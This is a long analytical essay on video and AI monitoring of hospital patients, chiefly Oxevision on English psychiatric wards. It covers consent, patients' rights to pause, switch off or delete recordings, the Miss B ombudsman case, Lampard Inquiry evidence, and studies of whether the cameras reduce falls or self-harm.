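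The argument is weaker when the patient has their own reason to want the camera. Someone who sleeps badly may prefer a camera reading to a nurse at the door, even if nobody has shown that cameras prevent harm. An opt-in rule lets that patient have the camera without imposing it on anyone else. However, one patient's preference justifies a camera only in that patient's bedroom, not the purchase of cameras for 25 wards.

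East London's trust told the inquiry that asking patients in seclusion for consent every time could delay safety monitoring, add to their distress and make it harder to carry out checks on time. It said these patients are often too unwell and distressed to discuss a camera. Oxevision's manufacturer claims more broadly that, on psychiatric wards, "unmonitored bedrooms introduce immediate, severe risks to vulnerable patients".

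Staff still have to check on a patient whose bedroom has no camera, and both London trusts that still use Oxevision tell staff that it doesn't replace those checks. If the system is only an extra safeguard, waiting for consent doesn't delay the checks. The wait matters more on a ward where staff miss checks. Brian O'Donnell, who works for the Essex trust, told the inquiry that it was sometimes impossible to check every patient as often as required. On such a ward, a patient without a camera may be in more danger that night, although the better remedy is more staff.

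East London's case is stronger because seclusion usually begins in a crisis, and a secluded patient may have just had a sedative that can slow breathing. The Mental Health Act's code of practice already requires a skilled member of staff to stay within sight and sound of the room at all times, but the camera also measures pulse and breathing when entering the room would be dangerous. That can justify switching it on before anyone has asked the patient.

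It doesn't justify never asking. While a patient is calm, staff could ask what they would want if they were ever secluded, and write the answer into the care plan. If nobody has asked before seclusion begins, staff could ask during the code's two-hourly nursing reviews.

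## The right to stop recording

A patient who asks staff to stop filming may want a short pause, for example while a nurse washes them or a relative talks to them, or may want the camera off for the rest of the stay. Some patients want to withdraw their consent, which also limits how the hospital can use the footage. Others want the hospital to delete existing footage. These requests need separate procedures, because different people can grant them and they take effect at different speeds.

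| Request | Who can carry it out | How soon it can work | Footage the hospital already holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Anyone at the bedside who can use the stop control | Seconds | Stays, including the moments before someone pressed the button |
| Switch off for the stay | A nurse, or on some psychiatric wards the clinical team | Minutes if a nurse can do it, days if a team has to meet | Stays until its normal time limit |
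| Withdraw consent | The patient, or whoever consented for them | At once for new filming | Earlier filming remains lawful, but uses that depend on consent must end |
| Delete | Whoever has a delete button, or the hospital after a formal request | Seconds with a button, a month or more without one | Disappears from the copies the hospital can find |

### Pausing for a wash or a private talk

Davoudi and colleagues don't report how often nurses and relatives used the Florida touchscreen to stop the recording or delete scenes. They mention that staff occasionally removed sensors during baths and clinical routines, or because the patient asked. Patients could therefore influence the monitoring by asking staff, even if they couldn't use the screen.

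The 2025 Mayo Clinic protocol by Raghu and colleagues lets staff, families and patients stop and restart the recording, but it doesn't describe what happens when they disagree. If a patient stops the camera and a daughter who wants the best possible data turns it on again, the patient has gained very little. A hospital could avoid this by letting only the patient end a pause that the patient began. A nurse could ask the patient about restarting after an agreed time.

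Many intensive care patients can't reach a screen to stop the recording. The Mayo software is meant to measure movement even in patients kept still by drugs or physical restraints, and a patient with tied wrists can't press anything. A large button next to the call bell would help some patients. For the rest, nurses should pause the camera before every wash without waiting for a request.

Patients with delirium may press the button by accident or because the camera frightens them. Staff should treat both as a real request, since in a study the only harm from a pause is lost data. Six half-hour pauses would remove three hours, or a modest 12.5%, of a day's video, but many of the gaps would fall when the patient was being moved or was upset. The Mayo team looks for such changes, because it defines fluctuation as the percentage variation in what the camera measures. It also assesses each patient's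 delirium four times a day and marks the matching moment in the video, so a pause during an assessment would leave the researchers with a score but no video to train on.

Pausing a patient camera should stop the picture, the sound and the rolling buffer. On a fall camera with a two-way speaker, blanking the technician's screen doesn't switch off the microphone in the room, which matters when a patient wants to talk privately. If the buffer keeps running, the server still records the patient in the shower chair while the nurse sees a blank screen.

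Someone who wants to hurt a patient could also pause the recording, so the system should log when each pause began and ended and which control started it. Staff should look into pauses that nobody can explain. They don't need to ask patients for a reason, because patients who have to justify wanting privacy will ask for it less often.

### Restarting the camera

After a pause, either a person or a timer has to turn the camera back on. Suppose people pause a patient's fall camera six times a day and must restart it by hand. If they forget one time in ten and nobody notices for four hours, the patient goes unmonitored for an average of 6 × 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 hours a day. If a timer restarts the camera instead, and 15% of care episodes last longer than the pause, the camera films part of 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 private moments a day on average.

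These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale of each error, and a hospital could replace them with its own from the log of pauses. On a 20-bed ward with a camera over every bed, forgotten restarts would leave 48 patient-hours a day unmonitored, equivalent to two patients having no camera all day. At the usual rate of 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 days of care, a patient would fall during those hours about once every 100 to 167 days. Over the same period, the timer would cause the cameras to film between 1,800 and 3,000 private moments.

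The comparison probably understates the danger of forgetting. Hospitals choose patients for cameras because they fall more often than average, and a patient may be most likely to try to get up soon after the nurse has gone. However, a working camera wouldn't have prevented all of those falls.

A timer that restarts the camera also leaves patients unmonitored after nurses finish caring for them. If nurses rely on a 30-minute timer and a wash takes 20 minutes, the camera stays off for ten minutes after they leave, which adds up to an hour over six such pauses. A shorter timer would reduce this unmonitored time, but the camera would restart during more washes.

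A reminder works better than either method. When the time runs out, the system could message the nurse and leave the camera off until somebody answers. If the reminder cut a forgotten pause from four hours to 20 minutes, the patient would go unmonitored for 12 minutes a day, and the camera would not film anyone being washed. But with the same figures, each patient would cause about 1.5 reminders a day, 0.9 for care that was still going on and 0.6 for forgotten restarts. That makes 30 a day on a 20-bed ward, a real burden but far fewer than the alerts that staff on Ardleigh Ward in Essex already handled.

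When the nurse leaves, the patient needs the camera again, so a sensor on the door could send a reminder to restart it. The sensor shouldn't restart the camera itself, because the nurse may only have gone to fetch a towel. Whichever method a hospital chooses, the patient should get a warning, such as a spoken message, before the camera comes back on.

Whether a paused camera should restart on a timer also depends on the camera's purpose. The researchers in the Mayo study have no good reason to use a timer, because they lose only some data if someone forgets to restart the camera. A timer makes more sense for a fall camera, because a patient could break a hip if nobody remembers to restart it.

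### Withdrawing consent

Under the EU's data protection regulation and its UK version, a patient whose consent is the legal ground for filming can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A hospital that accepted consent by a tick on a tablet can't require a letter or a meeting to withdraw it. Filming done with the patient's consent before the withdrawal remains lawful.

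Public hospitals in Europe usually rely on their public task, not consent, as the legal basis for recording, so patients can't stop it by withdrawing consent. They can object instead, and the hospital must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the patient's interests. While the hospital decides, the patient can ask it to restrict its use of the data. UK patients can object out loud to a member of staff, so a nurse who hears "please turn that off" may have received a legal objection without knowing it. On wards, patients often end up having to justify turning the camera off, although the law requires the hospital to justify using it.

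NHS England's principles for mental health wards also require that decisions to use patient-monitoring technology, and to collect and store patients' data with it, rest on consent or on a lawful process for people who can't give it. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust (2025) quoted this principle in a review of its own Oxevision pilot. Because the principle covers storage, a ward that closes the viewing screen but leaves the buffer running hasn't fully acted on a patient's withdrawal of consent.

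American patients have a weaker right under HIPAA. They can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their information for treatment, but the hospital can generally refuse. They may have a stronger claim under Medicare's conditions for hospitals, which give patients the right to refuse treatment. If a hospital films without written permission on the grounds that fall monitoring is part of treatment, a patient could argue that they have the right to refuse the camera. The hospital would find it awkward to reply that the camera isn't treatment, but the law on this isn't settled.

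### Deleting what the camera has filmed

In the UK and the EU, a hospital normally has a month to answer a request for deletion, and up to two months more if the request is complicated. It can refuse in some cases, including when professionals with a duty of secrecy need the health data for care, which probably covers much of the footage from a patient's room. HIPAA gives patients no general right to deletion. They can revoke a written authorisation for some uses, such as publicity, but this doesn't undo what the hospital has already done under it.

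A deletion request that takes a month makes no difference to Oxevision's clear video in Essex, because the software overwrites that video within a day. Requests matter more for saved clips, blurred video (which Oxehealth may keep for up to two years) and frames that developers have labelled. If a company has already trained software on those frames, deleting them doesn't remove what the software learned.

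In research, American regulators generally let researchers keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew. The Florida team did not face this decision, because the only two patients who withdrew did so before filming began.

The Florida touchscreen was much faster because it let a nurse or relative delete a scene on the spot. This suits the most common mistake, which is forgetting about the camera until halfway through washing a patient. A single button marked "pause and delete the last ten minutes" would correct it.

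A nurse or relative who had handled a patient roughly could use the delete button to destroy the evidence. To guard against this, the system could hide a deleted scene from everyone at once but erase it only after three days, unless the patient or an independent advocate asks to restore it.

The Florida team moved each patient's video to a server at discharge, after which the touchscreen's delete button probably no longer worked on it. A patient with delirium may not recover enough to care about the footage until around that time. Researchers could solve this by reviewing the footage with the patient before moving it, or by giving the patient a deadline for requesting deletions.

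### What professional rules require

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says in its guidance *Making and using visual and audio recordings of patients* that doctors should stop recording, where practicable, if the patient asks or if the recording is harming the consultation or treatment. Doctors must also make sure that patients do not feel pressured to agree to being recorded.

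This guidance covers recordings that doctors make to assess or treat a patient, as well as those they make for teaching or research. It excludes security cameras in the public areas of hospitals, but a patient's bedroom isn't a public area. The guidance therefore seems to cover clear video kept in a 24-hour buffer, but a camera that shows live pictures without storing them probably doesn't make a recording.

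The main limit of the council's guidance is that it doesn't bind most of the people responsible for ward cameras. Nurses and healthcare assistants operate most of the cameras, a contractor may maintain them, and hospital managers decide to buy them, but the council regulates none of these people in those roles. Still, a doctor on the ward can't easily disclaim responsibility if the clinical team decides to keep filming a patient who has asked it to stop. The phrase "where practicable" gives doctors some discretion, but switching off the camera in one bedroom is rarely difficult.

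In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, has long had a standard on filming. It required hospitals to tell patients that they could ask for filming to stop, and to let them withdraw consent before anyone used the images. The standard covered only images made for purposes other than the patient's care, so it would have applied to a television crew, a training video, or footage collected to improve a supplier's software, but not to a camera used to watch for falls.

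The Joint Commission removed more than 700 requirements from its hospital manual, effective January 2026, so hospitals need to check the current edition before relying on the old wording of its recording standard. Even if that standard is unchanged, it does not cover fall cameras, the most common cameras in hospitals. American patients who want a fall camera switched off depend mostly on the hospital's own policy and on their right to refuse treatment.

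### When a request becomes a clinical decision

On psychiatric wards in England, a patient's request to turn off Oxevision often leads to a discussion about safety. Cumbria, Northumberland, Tyne and Wear NHS Foundation Trust uses an opt-out system, in which the camera runs unless the patient objects. *Oxevision*, the trust's easy-read leaflet, explains that patients can ask to turn it off and that their doctor and staff team "will check if it is safe to do this". The team then decides based on its view of the risk.

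How quickly a ward responds to a request to stop recording matters, as well as what it decides. If a ward team decides on these requests at a weekly meeting and a patient asks the day after, the camera films for another six days before anyone considers the request. A ward could instead let any nurse switch the camera off at once and have the team review the decision afterwards. The team could still ask the patient to reconsider, but the camera would already be off.

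A patient's decision can also lapse. If a CNTW patient whose camera is off leaves the ward overnight, staff turn it on while the room is empty. When the patient comes back, staff discuss turning it off again, and do so only if they think it is safe. The leaflet doesn't give a reason, but staff may want an alert if somebody enters the empty room. The camera doesn't affect the patient's privacy while they are away, but they return to a working camera and have to ask again. Patients who go home for a night each week to prepare for discharge would have to ask every week. The software could instead restore the patient's setting as soon as they return.

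CNTW patients can't turn the camera off if they are in seclusion or if the police have brought them in under section 136 of the Mental Health Act. The trust tells them this is to keep them safe. There will often be a strong reason to film, but a rule that covers everyone in a certain room resembles the blanket use that NHS England rejects, unless staff also record why each person needs the camera.

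Safety can be a legitimate reason to refuse a patient's request to turn off the camera. The patient may be at immediate risk of suicide, and the alternative may be a nurse sitting in the room, which many people would find more intrusive. But CNTW also tells patients that Oxevision "does not replace staff". If that is true, a team that refuses to turn off the camera should be able to explain what it does that staff checks don't. A staff shortage isn't a good enough reason. According to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, the Royal College of Psychiatrists wants this technology used only for its clinical benefits, not because a ward has too few staff.

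Some wards haven't even offered a safety check. Hunt's *A private spy on the ward* tells the story of Eliza, a patient who was detained on a ward called Elm and read about the system in her welcome pack. She told staff that she didn't consent to the filming. They seemed confused, and told her that she couldn't opt out and that they didn't need her consent.

A patient whose request to stop recording is refused may still avoid the camera. Some patients have been so frightened of being watched that they slept in the bathroom or the corridor, where the bedroom camera can't measure their breathing. When this happens, the patient goes without a bed and staff don't get the readings that justified the refusal.

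### The Miss B case

Miss B went into a ward run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust in October 2021. Staff first kept her under one-to-one observation and later let her be alone in her room. Woodward's BBC report, *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*, said that when she showered, staff came in to tell her how many minutes she had been there, complained about the number of alerts and asked her to hurry. She told the BBC that she felt watched all the time, "like never being alone, but also no-one's there".

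A patient asked whether the system was recording her and how long the trust kept the video, and staff gave her contradictory answers. She said the ward displayed no information about the camera and nobody had asked for her consent. When she asked staff to turn off the camera in her room, they refused. She stayed for another five or six months and said her anxiety was the worst it had ever been.

When Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust bought the software, it listed the bathroom timer separately from the module that reads pulse and breathing. If staff could turn off the timer for one room, they could have stopped the interruptions in the shower at once while they considered the rest of her request. When a camera has several functions, patients should be able to refuse each one separately.

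The ombudsman partly upheld Miss B's complaint in 2026. Stop Oxevision dates the order to March, and Williamson dates the ruling to April. The findings covered the refusal to turn the camera off, as well as consent, information and record-keeping. Neither Williamson nor Woodward reports which part the ombudsman rejected.

The finding that records were inadequate makes the refusal harder to defend. Staff may have had a clinical reason to keep the camera on, but the trust couldn't show what it was, who had weighed it or whether anyone had reconsidered it during the following months. A short entry for each refusal, with the reason, the name of the person who decided and a review date, would have taken staff a few minutes.

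Rebecca Hilsenrath, the ombudsman's chief executive, said that the use of technology "must follow national guidelines" and that this had not happened. She can't have meant only the principles NHS England published in February 2025, because they came out more than three years after Miss B's admission. Other trusts therefore can't assume that pre-2025 refusals to stop recording are safe from complaint.

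The £925 in compensation comes to about £5 to £6 a day for those last months on the ward. The instruction to change its policies mattered more to the trust. Ann Sheridan, its executive nurse, apologised to Miss B personally and promised to change how staff seek consent on every ward. According to minutes of an extraordinary board meeting quoted by Stop Oxevision, the trust adopted its opt-in rule after a rapid review and commissioned a wider review of the technology.

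About four and a half years passed between Miss B's admission and that change. The new rule would have protected her from the start, because the camera would have stayed off unless she agreed. It helps less when a patient agrees and later regrets it, so the trust also needs an equally firm rule that a nurse turns the camera off as soon as the patient asks.

In December 2025 Brenda Campbell, a barrister who represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision, asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust safely halt the use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months, on wards for adults, older people and children. Stop Oxevision reported that by October 2026 the call covered the whole of England and that lawyers for the charity INQUEST also backed it. The inquiry's final recommendations aren't due until 2028, so an earlier halt would depend on an interim recommendation. A ward that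 has used the alerts for years may well need the three months to reorganise its checks. A single patient who wants the camera off needn't wait that long, because staff can start extra checks on one room within the hour.

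## Does the monitoring help enough to justify the intrusion?

Even with every safeguard in place, a hospital can't justify a camera that does patients no good. European courts and regulators judge intrusions on privacy by a test of proportionality, which the UK Supreme Court set out in 2013 in a case about an Iranian bank. For a hospital camera, the test comes to four questions:

1. Is there a real problem, serious enough to justify limiting someone's privacy?
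2. Does the camera help to solve it?
3. Would something less intrusive work as well?
4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people filmed?

Few people dispute that patients break hips on general wards and kill themselves on psychiatric ones. Safeguards can reduce the harm to the people filmed, and perhaps the hospital should have chosen a less intrusive device, such as a depth sensor. But a lens cover or a short rolling buffer doesn't help a camera prevent falls, so the hospital needs separate evidence that the monitoring works.

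### Falls on general wards

The South Korean hospital that asked patients to sign for its cameras at admission later checked whether the cameras had reduced falls. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compares admissions to the ward in 2020 and 2021, before the cameras, with admissions in 2023 and 2024. It leaves out 2022, when staff were still getting used to the system, and matches 3,002 admissions from each period by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay.

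Patients fell 17 times with the cameras and 20 times without them, or 1.017 and 1.286 times per 1,000 patient-days. The rate was 21% lower with the cameras, but chance could easily explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted for body weight and fall-risk scores, the odds of a fall were 48% higher with the cameras, though the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower odds to odds 3.6 times as high. Six falls with the cameras caused injury, compared with four without them.

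The two groups also differed in ways that the matching didn't remove. About 5% of the filmed admissions had the highest risk scores, against 1% of the others, and many records had no score. The earlier period included the pandemic, when the hospital restricted visits. The researchers counted only falls that staff reported, so if the cameras revealed falls that would previously have gone unnoticed, the later period would have looked worse. One of the authors works for the company that makes the system.

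The study was also far too small to reliably detect a 21% drop at these rates. That would have required roughly 250,000 patient-days in each group, and the study had about 16,000. Its result therefore doesn't rule out either a useful benefit or some harm.

Even if real, a drop of that size would be modest, at one fewer fall for every 3,700 patient-days on camera. With all 38 beds in the monitored rooms full, that is one fewer fall every 14 weeks.

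The software's design may explain part of the disappointing result. It alerted nurses when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting, or bending at the waist. A patient who is lying or sitting on the floor has usually already fallen. An alert at that point can shorten the patient's time on the floor, but the researchers had no data on how quickly nurses came.

The Korean paper summarises studies of systems that react earlier, which have reported better results. In 2022 Hogan Quigley and colleagues reported that falls went from 3.93 to 3.37 per 1,000 patient-days after technicians began watching patients by video, but the Korean researchers note that the study reported no test of statistical significance. Ergai and colleagues found in 2024 that falls with injuries dropped by 39%, from 0.648 to 0.394, while total falls didn't change. In 2025 Tyransky and colleagues reported 59%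 fewer falls when software also showed the technicians shifts in a patient's centre of gravity. An Italian team also reported fewer falls that year, using software that alerts nurses when a patient tries to leave the bed or stays too long in the toilet.

Comparing falls before and after a hospital installs cameras tends to overstate how much the cameras help. Hospitals often buy them after an unusually bad year, so falls would probably have dropped anyway, and they may retrain staff at the same time.

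### Replacing a sitter or adding a camera

Stephen and colleagues show that hospitals mean different things when they say that video monitoring works. Some mean that fewer patients fall, and others that falls stay the same while the hospital pays for fewer sitters. An earlier review of eight video studies, which Stephen and colleagues cite, mostly supports the claim about sitters. Hospitals used fewer sitters without an increase in falls, and sometimes with a decrease. But none of the studies was a randomised trial, and hospitals with poor results may not have published them.

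A patient who would otherwise have a stranger sitting by the bed all day may find a camera less intrusive, so a hospital can justify using one if it keeps the patient as safe as the sitter would. But a patient who would otherwise have nobody watching loses privacy, and the hospital can justify that only if the camera reduces falls or injuries.

A bed alarm, which sounds when the patient gets up, is a less intrusive alternative to a camera. However, Stephen and colleagues report that pooled studies and a later randomised trial found no reduction in falls with heavy use of these alarms. The noise also disturbs sleep and can agitate patients. This weakens the argument for using alarms instead of cameras, but it also raises doubts about cameras that only send alerts, since the nurse may still be too far away to prevent a fall.

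A technician with a speaker can act faster by asking the patient to wait. In the studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, technicians did this between 1.2 and 10 times per patient each shift. But the patient has to understand and obey. Hospitals often excluded patients who couldn't hear, didn't speak English or were too confused to follow instructions, and some assigned a sitter to patients who needed more than three interventions in half an hour. Technicians therefore help most with patients who forget that they shouldn't get up alone but will listen when reminded.

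### Studies of Oxevision

The evidence for cameras on psychiatric wards is weaker. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance on these wards, nine of them on camera systems like Oxevision, and rated half of the 32 as low quality. The results on self-harm, violence and cost were weak or inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that the technologies made wards safer or cheaper. They couldn't combine the results into one estimate because the studies measured different things in different ways.

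Nine of the 32 papers declared a conflict of interest, including at least three on Oxevision. Suppliers often take part in medical research, and their involvement doesn't make a result wrong. The risk of bias is greater when researchers don't fix their method of analysis in advance, because those who hope for a benefit can then choose the calculation that shows one.

In July 2026 two biostatisticians from the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026). None was a randomised trial of Oxevision on psychiatric wards. They found "only limited and cautious support" for using the system there. The table shows four of the studies they discussed.

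| Where | Comparison | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One men's psychiatric intensive care ward | 31 patients, a year before and a year after | Fewer assaults, and less emergency sedation after them | No wards without cameras to compare |
| Two dementia wards | 12 months before, 22 months after | Fewer falls at night and fewer emergency department visits | No comparison wards, and only two wards in one hospital |
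| One men's and one women's ward | Before and after, alongside wards without cameras | 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the other wards | Self-harm rose on the wards without cameras |
| Wards at six trusts | Combined results from before and after | Fewer safety incidents | Assumed that the effect was the same everywhere |

The first three studies all took place at Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust, and Oxehealth employees worked on at least two of them.

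The 44% reduction in the table needs the most careful interpretation. Self-harm in bedrooms fell by 22% on the wards with cameras, a change that chance could explain, but rose on the comparison wards without cameras. The 44% figure is the reduction relative to those comparison wards. For a fall to 78% of the old rate to count as a 44% relative reduction, the rate on the comparison wards must have risen by about 39%, since 0.78 divided by 1.39 is 0.56. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore comes from an unexplained increase on the wards without cameras.

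The calculation is legitimate if the comparison wards show what would have happened on the camera wards without cameras. That would be a fair assumption with many randomly chosen wards, and Donnelly said a consistent rise across them would make the 22% drop more impressive. But one or two very unwell patients could have caused the rise in a handful of wards that the trust chose itself.

A journal retracted the first version of the six-trust study, published in 2023, because some authors hadn't listed their jobs at Oxehealth as a conflict of interest. They had named Oxehealth as their employer elsewhere in the paper, but the journal had hidden that section from its reviewers. The authors disagreed with the retraction and published an expanded version in 2026. Donnelly and Christodoulou still gave it little weight, because pooling small before-and-after studies doesn't remove their flaws.

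The statisticians saw low to moderate support for the claim that Oxevision improves some kinds of safety, with great uncertainty about how much. They also noted that its pulse and breathing readings can match those taken by staff if the patient keeps still, though tattoos can interfere and the tests covered only a certain range of skin tones. The studies on psychiatric wards didn't report patients' skin colour, so a trust can't tell from them whether the system works equally well for everyone it films.

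### Whether a trial is possible

Fiona Scolding, the barrister for Oxehealth, suggested to the statisticians that large trials are hard to run in mental health. There are fewer beds than in general hospitals, some patients can't consent, and it would be unethical to withhold a treatment that staff know to be useful.

The ethical objection holds only if somebody already knows the cameras help, which is in dispute. Donnelly said researchers could randomly assign either patients or rooms. They could also give some participants the technology at the start and others later, so that everyone eventually gets it. Researchers could do this with wards that have already agreed to install cameras.

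Suicides on wards are rare, so even a large trial might not show whether cameras prevent them. Researchers could still measure self-harm, how quickly staff respond, how well patients sleep and how many feel worse. Trusts may never get proof that cameras reduce deaths, but that does not justify going without evidence on these other outcomes.

### Savings that depend on fewer staff hours

Part of the case for Oxevision is financial, since money saved on one ward could pay for care on another. Donnelly and Christodoulou examined four economic studies, all of which found savings and declared conflicts of interest.

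The savings depended mainly on one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a patient all the time. One study assumed that Oxevision cut those hours by 20%, but the data behind that figure were compatible with anything from a 36% cut to a 13% increase. Without that cut, the system no longer saved money on acute adult wards. A study of psychiatric intensive care estimated savings of about £72,000 a year for an average ward, but £1,140 when one-to-one observation was left out. The journal retracted another of the four studies on 15 July 2026, partly because its authors hadn't seen all the clinical data they used.

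Several trusts tell patients that Oxevision doesn't replace staff, but most of the savings predicted by these calculations depend on patients spending fewer hours with a nurse. Some patients might be glad of that, but others would lose the human contact they most need, and the models don't account for that loss.

### What alert counts can show

Oxevision's manufacturer says the system flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 cases of self-harm on the Essex trust's wards. These counts suggest that the software can draw attention to real emergencies, but they don't show how many it missed, how many of the flagged incidents staff would have found anyway, or whether any patient was less badly hurt as a result.

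The incident counts should also be compared with the number of alerts. Ardleigh Ward in Essex alone had alerts at a rate of at least 58,000 a year. Even if all 1,371 incidents had happened on that ward in one year, only about one alert in 42 would have marked an emergency. A low rate of real emergencies can be acceptable when the emergency is a possible suicide, but staff learn to expect that nothing is wrong.

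Alerts could still plausibly save lives. If staff check a patient every 15 minutes, someone who comes to harm between checks waits an average of seven and a half minutes, and up to 15. An alert after three minutes in the bathroom could bring help several minutes sooner. But this works only if somebody goes to the room, and staff on Ardleigh Ward reset most alerts within 15 seconds.

A trust could assess how useful the alerts are by recording how long staff took to reach the patient after each one, what they found, and whether a scheduled check was about to happen. It would also have to search its incident reports for emergencies that triggered no alert. The trust already holds most of this information in its alert logs and patients' notes.

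### Deaths and missed alerts

Morgan-Rose Hart, an 18-year-old patient of the Essex trust, died in July 2022 after staff found her unresponsive in a bathroom at a unit in Harlow. Her inquest heard that Oxevision had raised an alert about how long she had been there, but nobody had checked on her in time. A better camera wouldn't have helped, since the system had already raised the alert.

Campaigners have told the Lampard Inquiry that staff relied on cameras instead of checking patients in person, and that some patients died as a result, Hits Radio reported. Evidence from staff supports the first part of this claim. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, confirmed using Oxevision for observations at set intervals, including those of Adam Steel, whose care the inquiry is examining. Her only training came from another assistant who showed her the system. Dawn Low, who also worked on the trust's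 wards, said the alerts made constant noise. "I think they were just carrying on and ignoring it," she said of her colleagues.

It is harder to establish that the cameras caused deaths. Staff on an understaffed ward may have missed checks before the cameras arrived, and a remote look at a patient may have been better than none. The cameras may also have made the staff shortage easier to tolerate. To separate the two effects, the inquiry would need records of completed checks on the same wards before and after installation, but witnesses have said some observation records were unreliable.

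Jill Archibald, the inquiry's nursing expert, couldn't see a direct link between Oxevision and better care for any of the patients whose cases she reviewed. In her experience, the system works only if one member of staff carries the portable device and answers its alerts, so "it's not saved time". The system did give staff some idea of what patients were doing when they were alone in their rooms.

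Other staff also disagreed about its value. Chloe Cawston, who works for the Essex trust, found it good for monitoring physical health and sleep. Her colleague Zoe Bunting saw little benefit apart from making it harder for staff to fill in observation records afterwards.

### What patients, families and staff say

Of the 35 studies of fall monitoring that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, 86% covered staff views. The only one devoted entirely to patients was a conference abstract in which a clinician interpreted their experience. Nurses generally thought video monitoring worked, and 94% of those in one study wanted it available. Many American nurses still preferred a sitter, who can catch a falling patient.

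The best figures from patients come from a US survey of 52 patients and relatives. In it, 42% said that video monitoring protected patients' safety "very well", and only three people expressed concerns. However, 33% said that nobody had explained the monitoring, and 44% said that nobody had explained how the hospital protected their privacy. Some respondents may have had no concerns because they did not know enough about the monitoring.

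Families of care home residents worried that cameras would replace contact with staff, although a small pilot of a depth-sensing system found no such change. Some doctors thought the cameras intruded more on them than on patients.

Supporters of remote checks say the checks let patients sleep. In the studies in the review, Danish nurses and Swedish care home staff both thought so, but these are impressions rather than measurements of sleep. Donnelly pointed out that a patient might sleep better without interruptions but feel neglected after going longer without seeing anyone. Patients have more often described distress, as Miss B did. People who complain aren't a random sample, so these accounts show that the harm can be serious but not how common it is.

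The eight Australians whom McKay and Shaban interviewed about cameras for checking hand hygiene were more welcoming. All of them would accept the cameras if they knew the recordings would improve care. One had been treated so badly by a nurse that they wished there had been a camera in the room. Another worried that staff might switch the cameras off to hide misconduct.

Their agreement depended on the benefit, so a high approval rate can't make up for missing evidence that the monitoring works.

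### Which safeguards change people's minds

McKay and Shaban came closest to testing individual safeguards. They showed participants videos of a camera system and asked which features made it more acceptable. All the participants liked the staff-activated recording, six wanted a light or sign to show when the camera was recording, and six wanted patients to be able to turn it off. They also favoured blurred faces and a camera placed above and behind the patient. Silent video mattered less to them until the researchers explained that recording sound might make people more guarded about what they said.

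The eight participants said what they thought they would want, so their answers don't show what they would do in a hospital bed. It is also unclear from the interviews how much each feature mattered to them, because they valued the features as a package.

Stephen and colleagues report that three features eased privacy worries in hospitals: no recording, privacy screens during personal care, and images that don't identify the patient. The studies behind this finding didn't give some patients a camera with one of these features and others the same camera without it. The laboratory experiments on webcam lights compared signals, but they measured whether people noticed them, not whether people felt better about the camera.

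The missing experiment would test whether more patients enrol when they can cover the camera's lens, and a hospital could run it at little cost. The Mayo Clinic's delirium researchers, for example, could have offered half of the patients they approached a lens cover that they could close themselves. The researchers approached enough patients to form two groups of about 310, which would have been large enough to detect a rise in enrolment from 23% to 33%.

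Patients' agreement alone would be a poor measure of a safeguard, because it might persuade them without protecting them. Researchers should also record how often patients pause the camera, whether they ask to have it removed, and how they feel about it after a few days.

### Weighing benefit against harm

When a barrister asked whether Oxevision's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, Donnelly replied that this was "not a statistical question". Privacy and safety can't be measured in the same unit, so somebody has to judge how to weigh them, though the evidence can at least clarify what is being weighed.

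The case for using cameras to prevent falls is strongest for a patient who would otherwise have a sitter, can follow a technician's instructions and needs watching for two or three days. Replacing the sitter with a camera gives the patient some time alone with little loss of safety, as far as the studies show. The case is much weaker for filming everyone in a shared room. If the Korean result were real, filming would prevent one fall every 14 weeks, and a patient at low risk would give up privacy mainly for the benefit of others.

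A trust that films every bedroom on a psychiatric ward has trouble justifying it even before weighing the harm to patients, because it can't show that the cameras work. The harm can also be greater on these wards, since a camera can worsen the illness that brought the patient to hospital. The case for monitoring is stronger for patients who ask for remote checks, and in seclusion, where directly measuring a sedated patient's breathing is obviously useful even without a trial.

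The more a measure intrudes on patients, the more evidence a hospital should have before adopting it. Supporters of the cameras can fairly point out that weak evidence of benefit isn't evidence of no benefit, and that hospitals adopt many things without randomised trials. But many of those things, such as new mattresses, usually don't require filming patients while they sleep.

Researchers are still finding out whether camera software can measure delirium, so no hospital can yet claim that it improves care. For now, the justification for recording is what the research might discover, and it applies only to people who agree to take part.

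### The Lampard Inquiry after October 2026

English trusts have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Leicestershire told the inquiry that it decided against Oxevision after a pilot because there wasn't enough evidence for it and the trust already had other technology for some of the same tasks. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys uses the system but was reviewing it in July 2026 and hadn't ruled out stopping.

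The Lampard Inquiry is examining the deaths of more than 2,000 people. Kate Lampard took up the use of technology before making her final recommendations because it might affect patients who are on wards now. The inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) announced a hearing from 5 October on resuscitation and the observation of patients, including by camera. The government's health department asked to discuss the evidence and any interim recommendations with NHS England beforehand, and Lampard agreed. This should make a quick response easier, since trusts look to NHS England for guidance on these systems.

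She has two main options for interim recommendations on Oxevision. One is to let trusts keep it under stricter conditions, like those Archibald proposed. Besides consent and a clinical reason, Archibald wants a log of each staff member's access, a national minimum standard for responding to alerts, audits that include patients and families, and in-person training. These conditions would address many of the failures witnesses described, but they wouldn't provide the missing evidence that Oxevision helps.

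The other option is to suspend the system, as the bereaved families' lawyers asked in October. NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) argues that trusts must stop using it immediately in all settings. The manufacturer replied, according to EconoTimes, that the system has helped staff respond to safety incidents.

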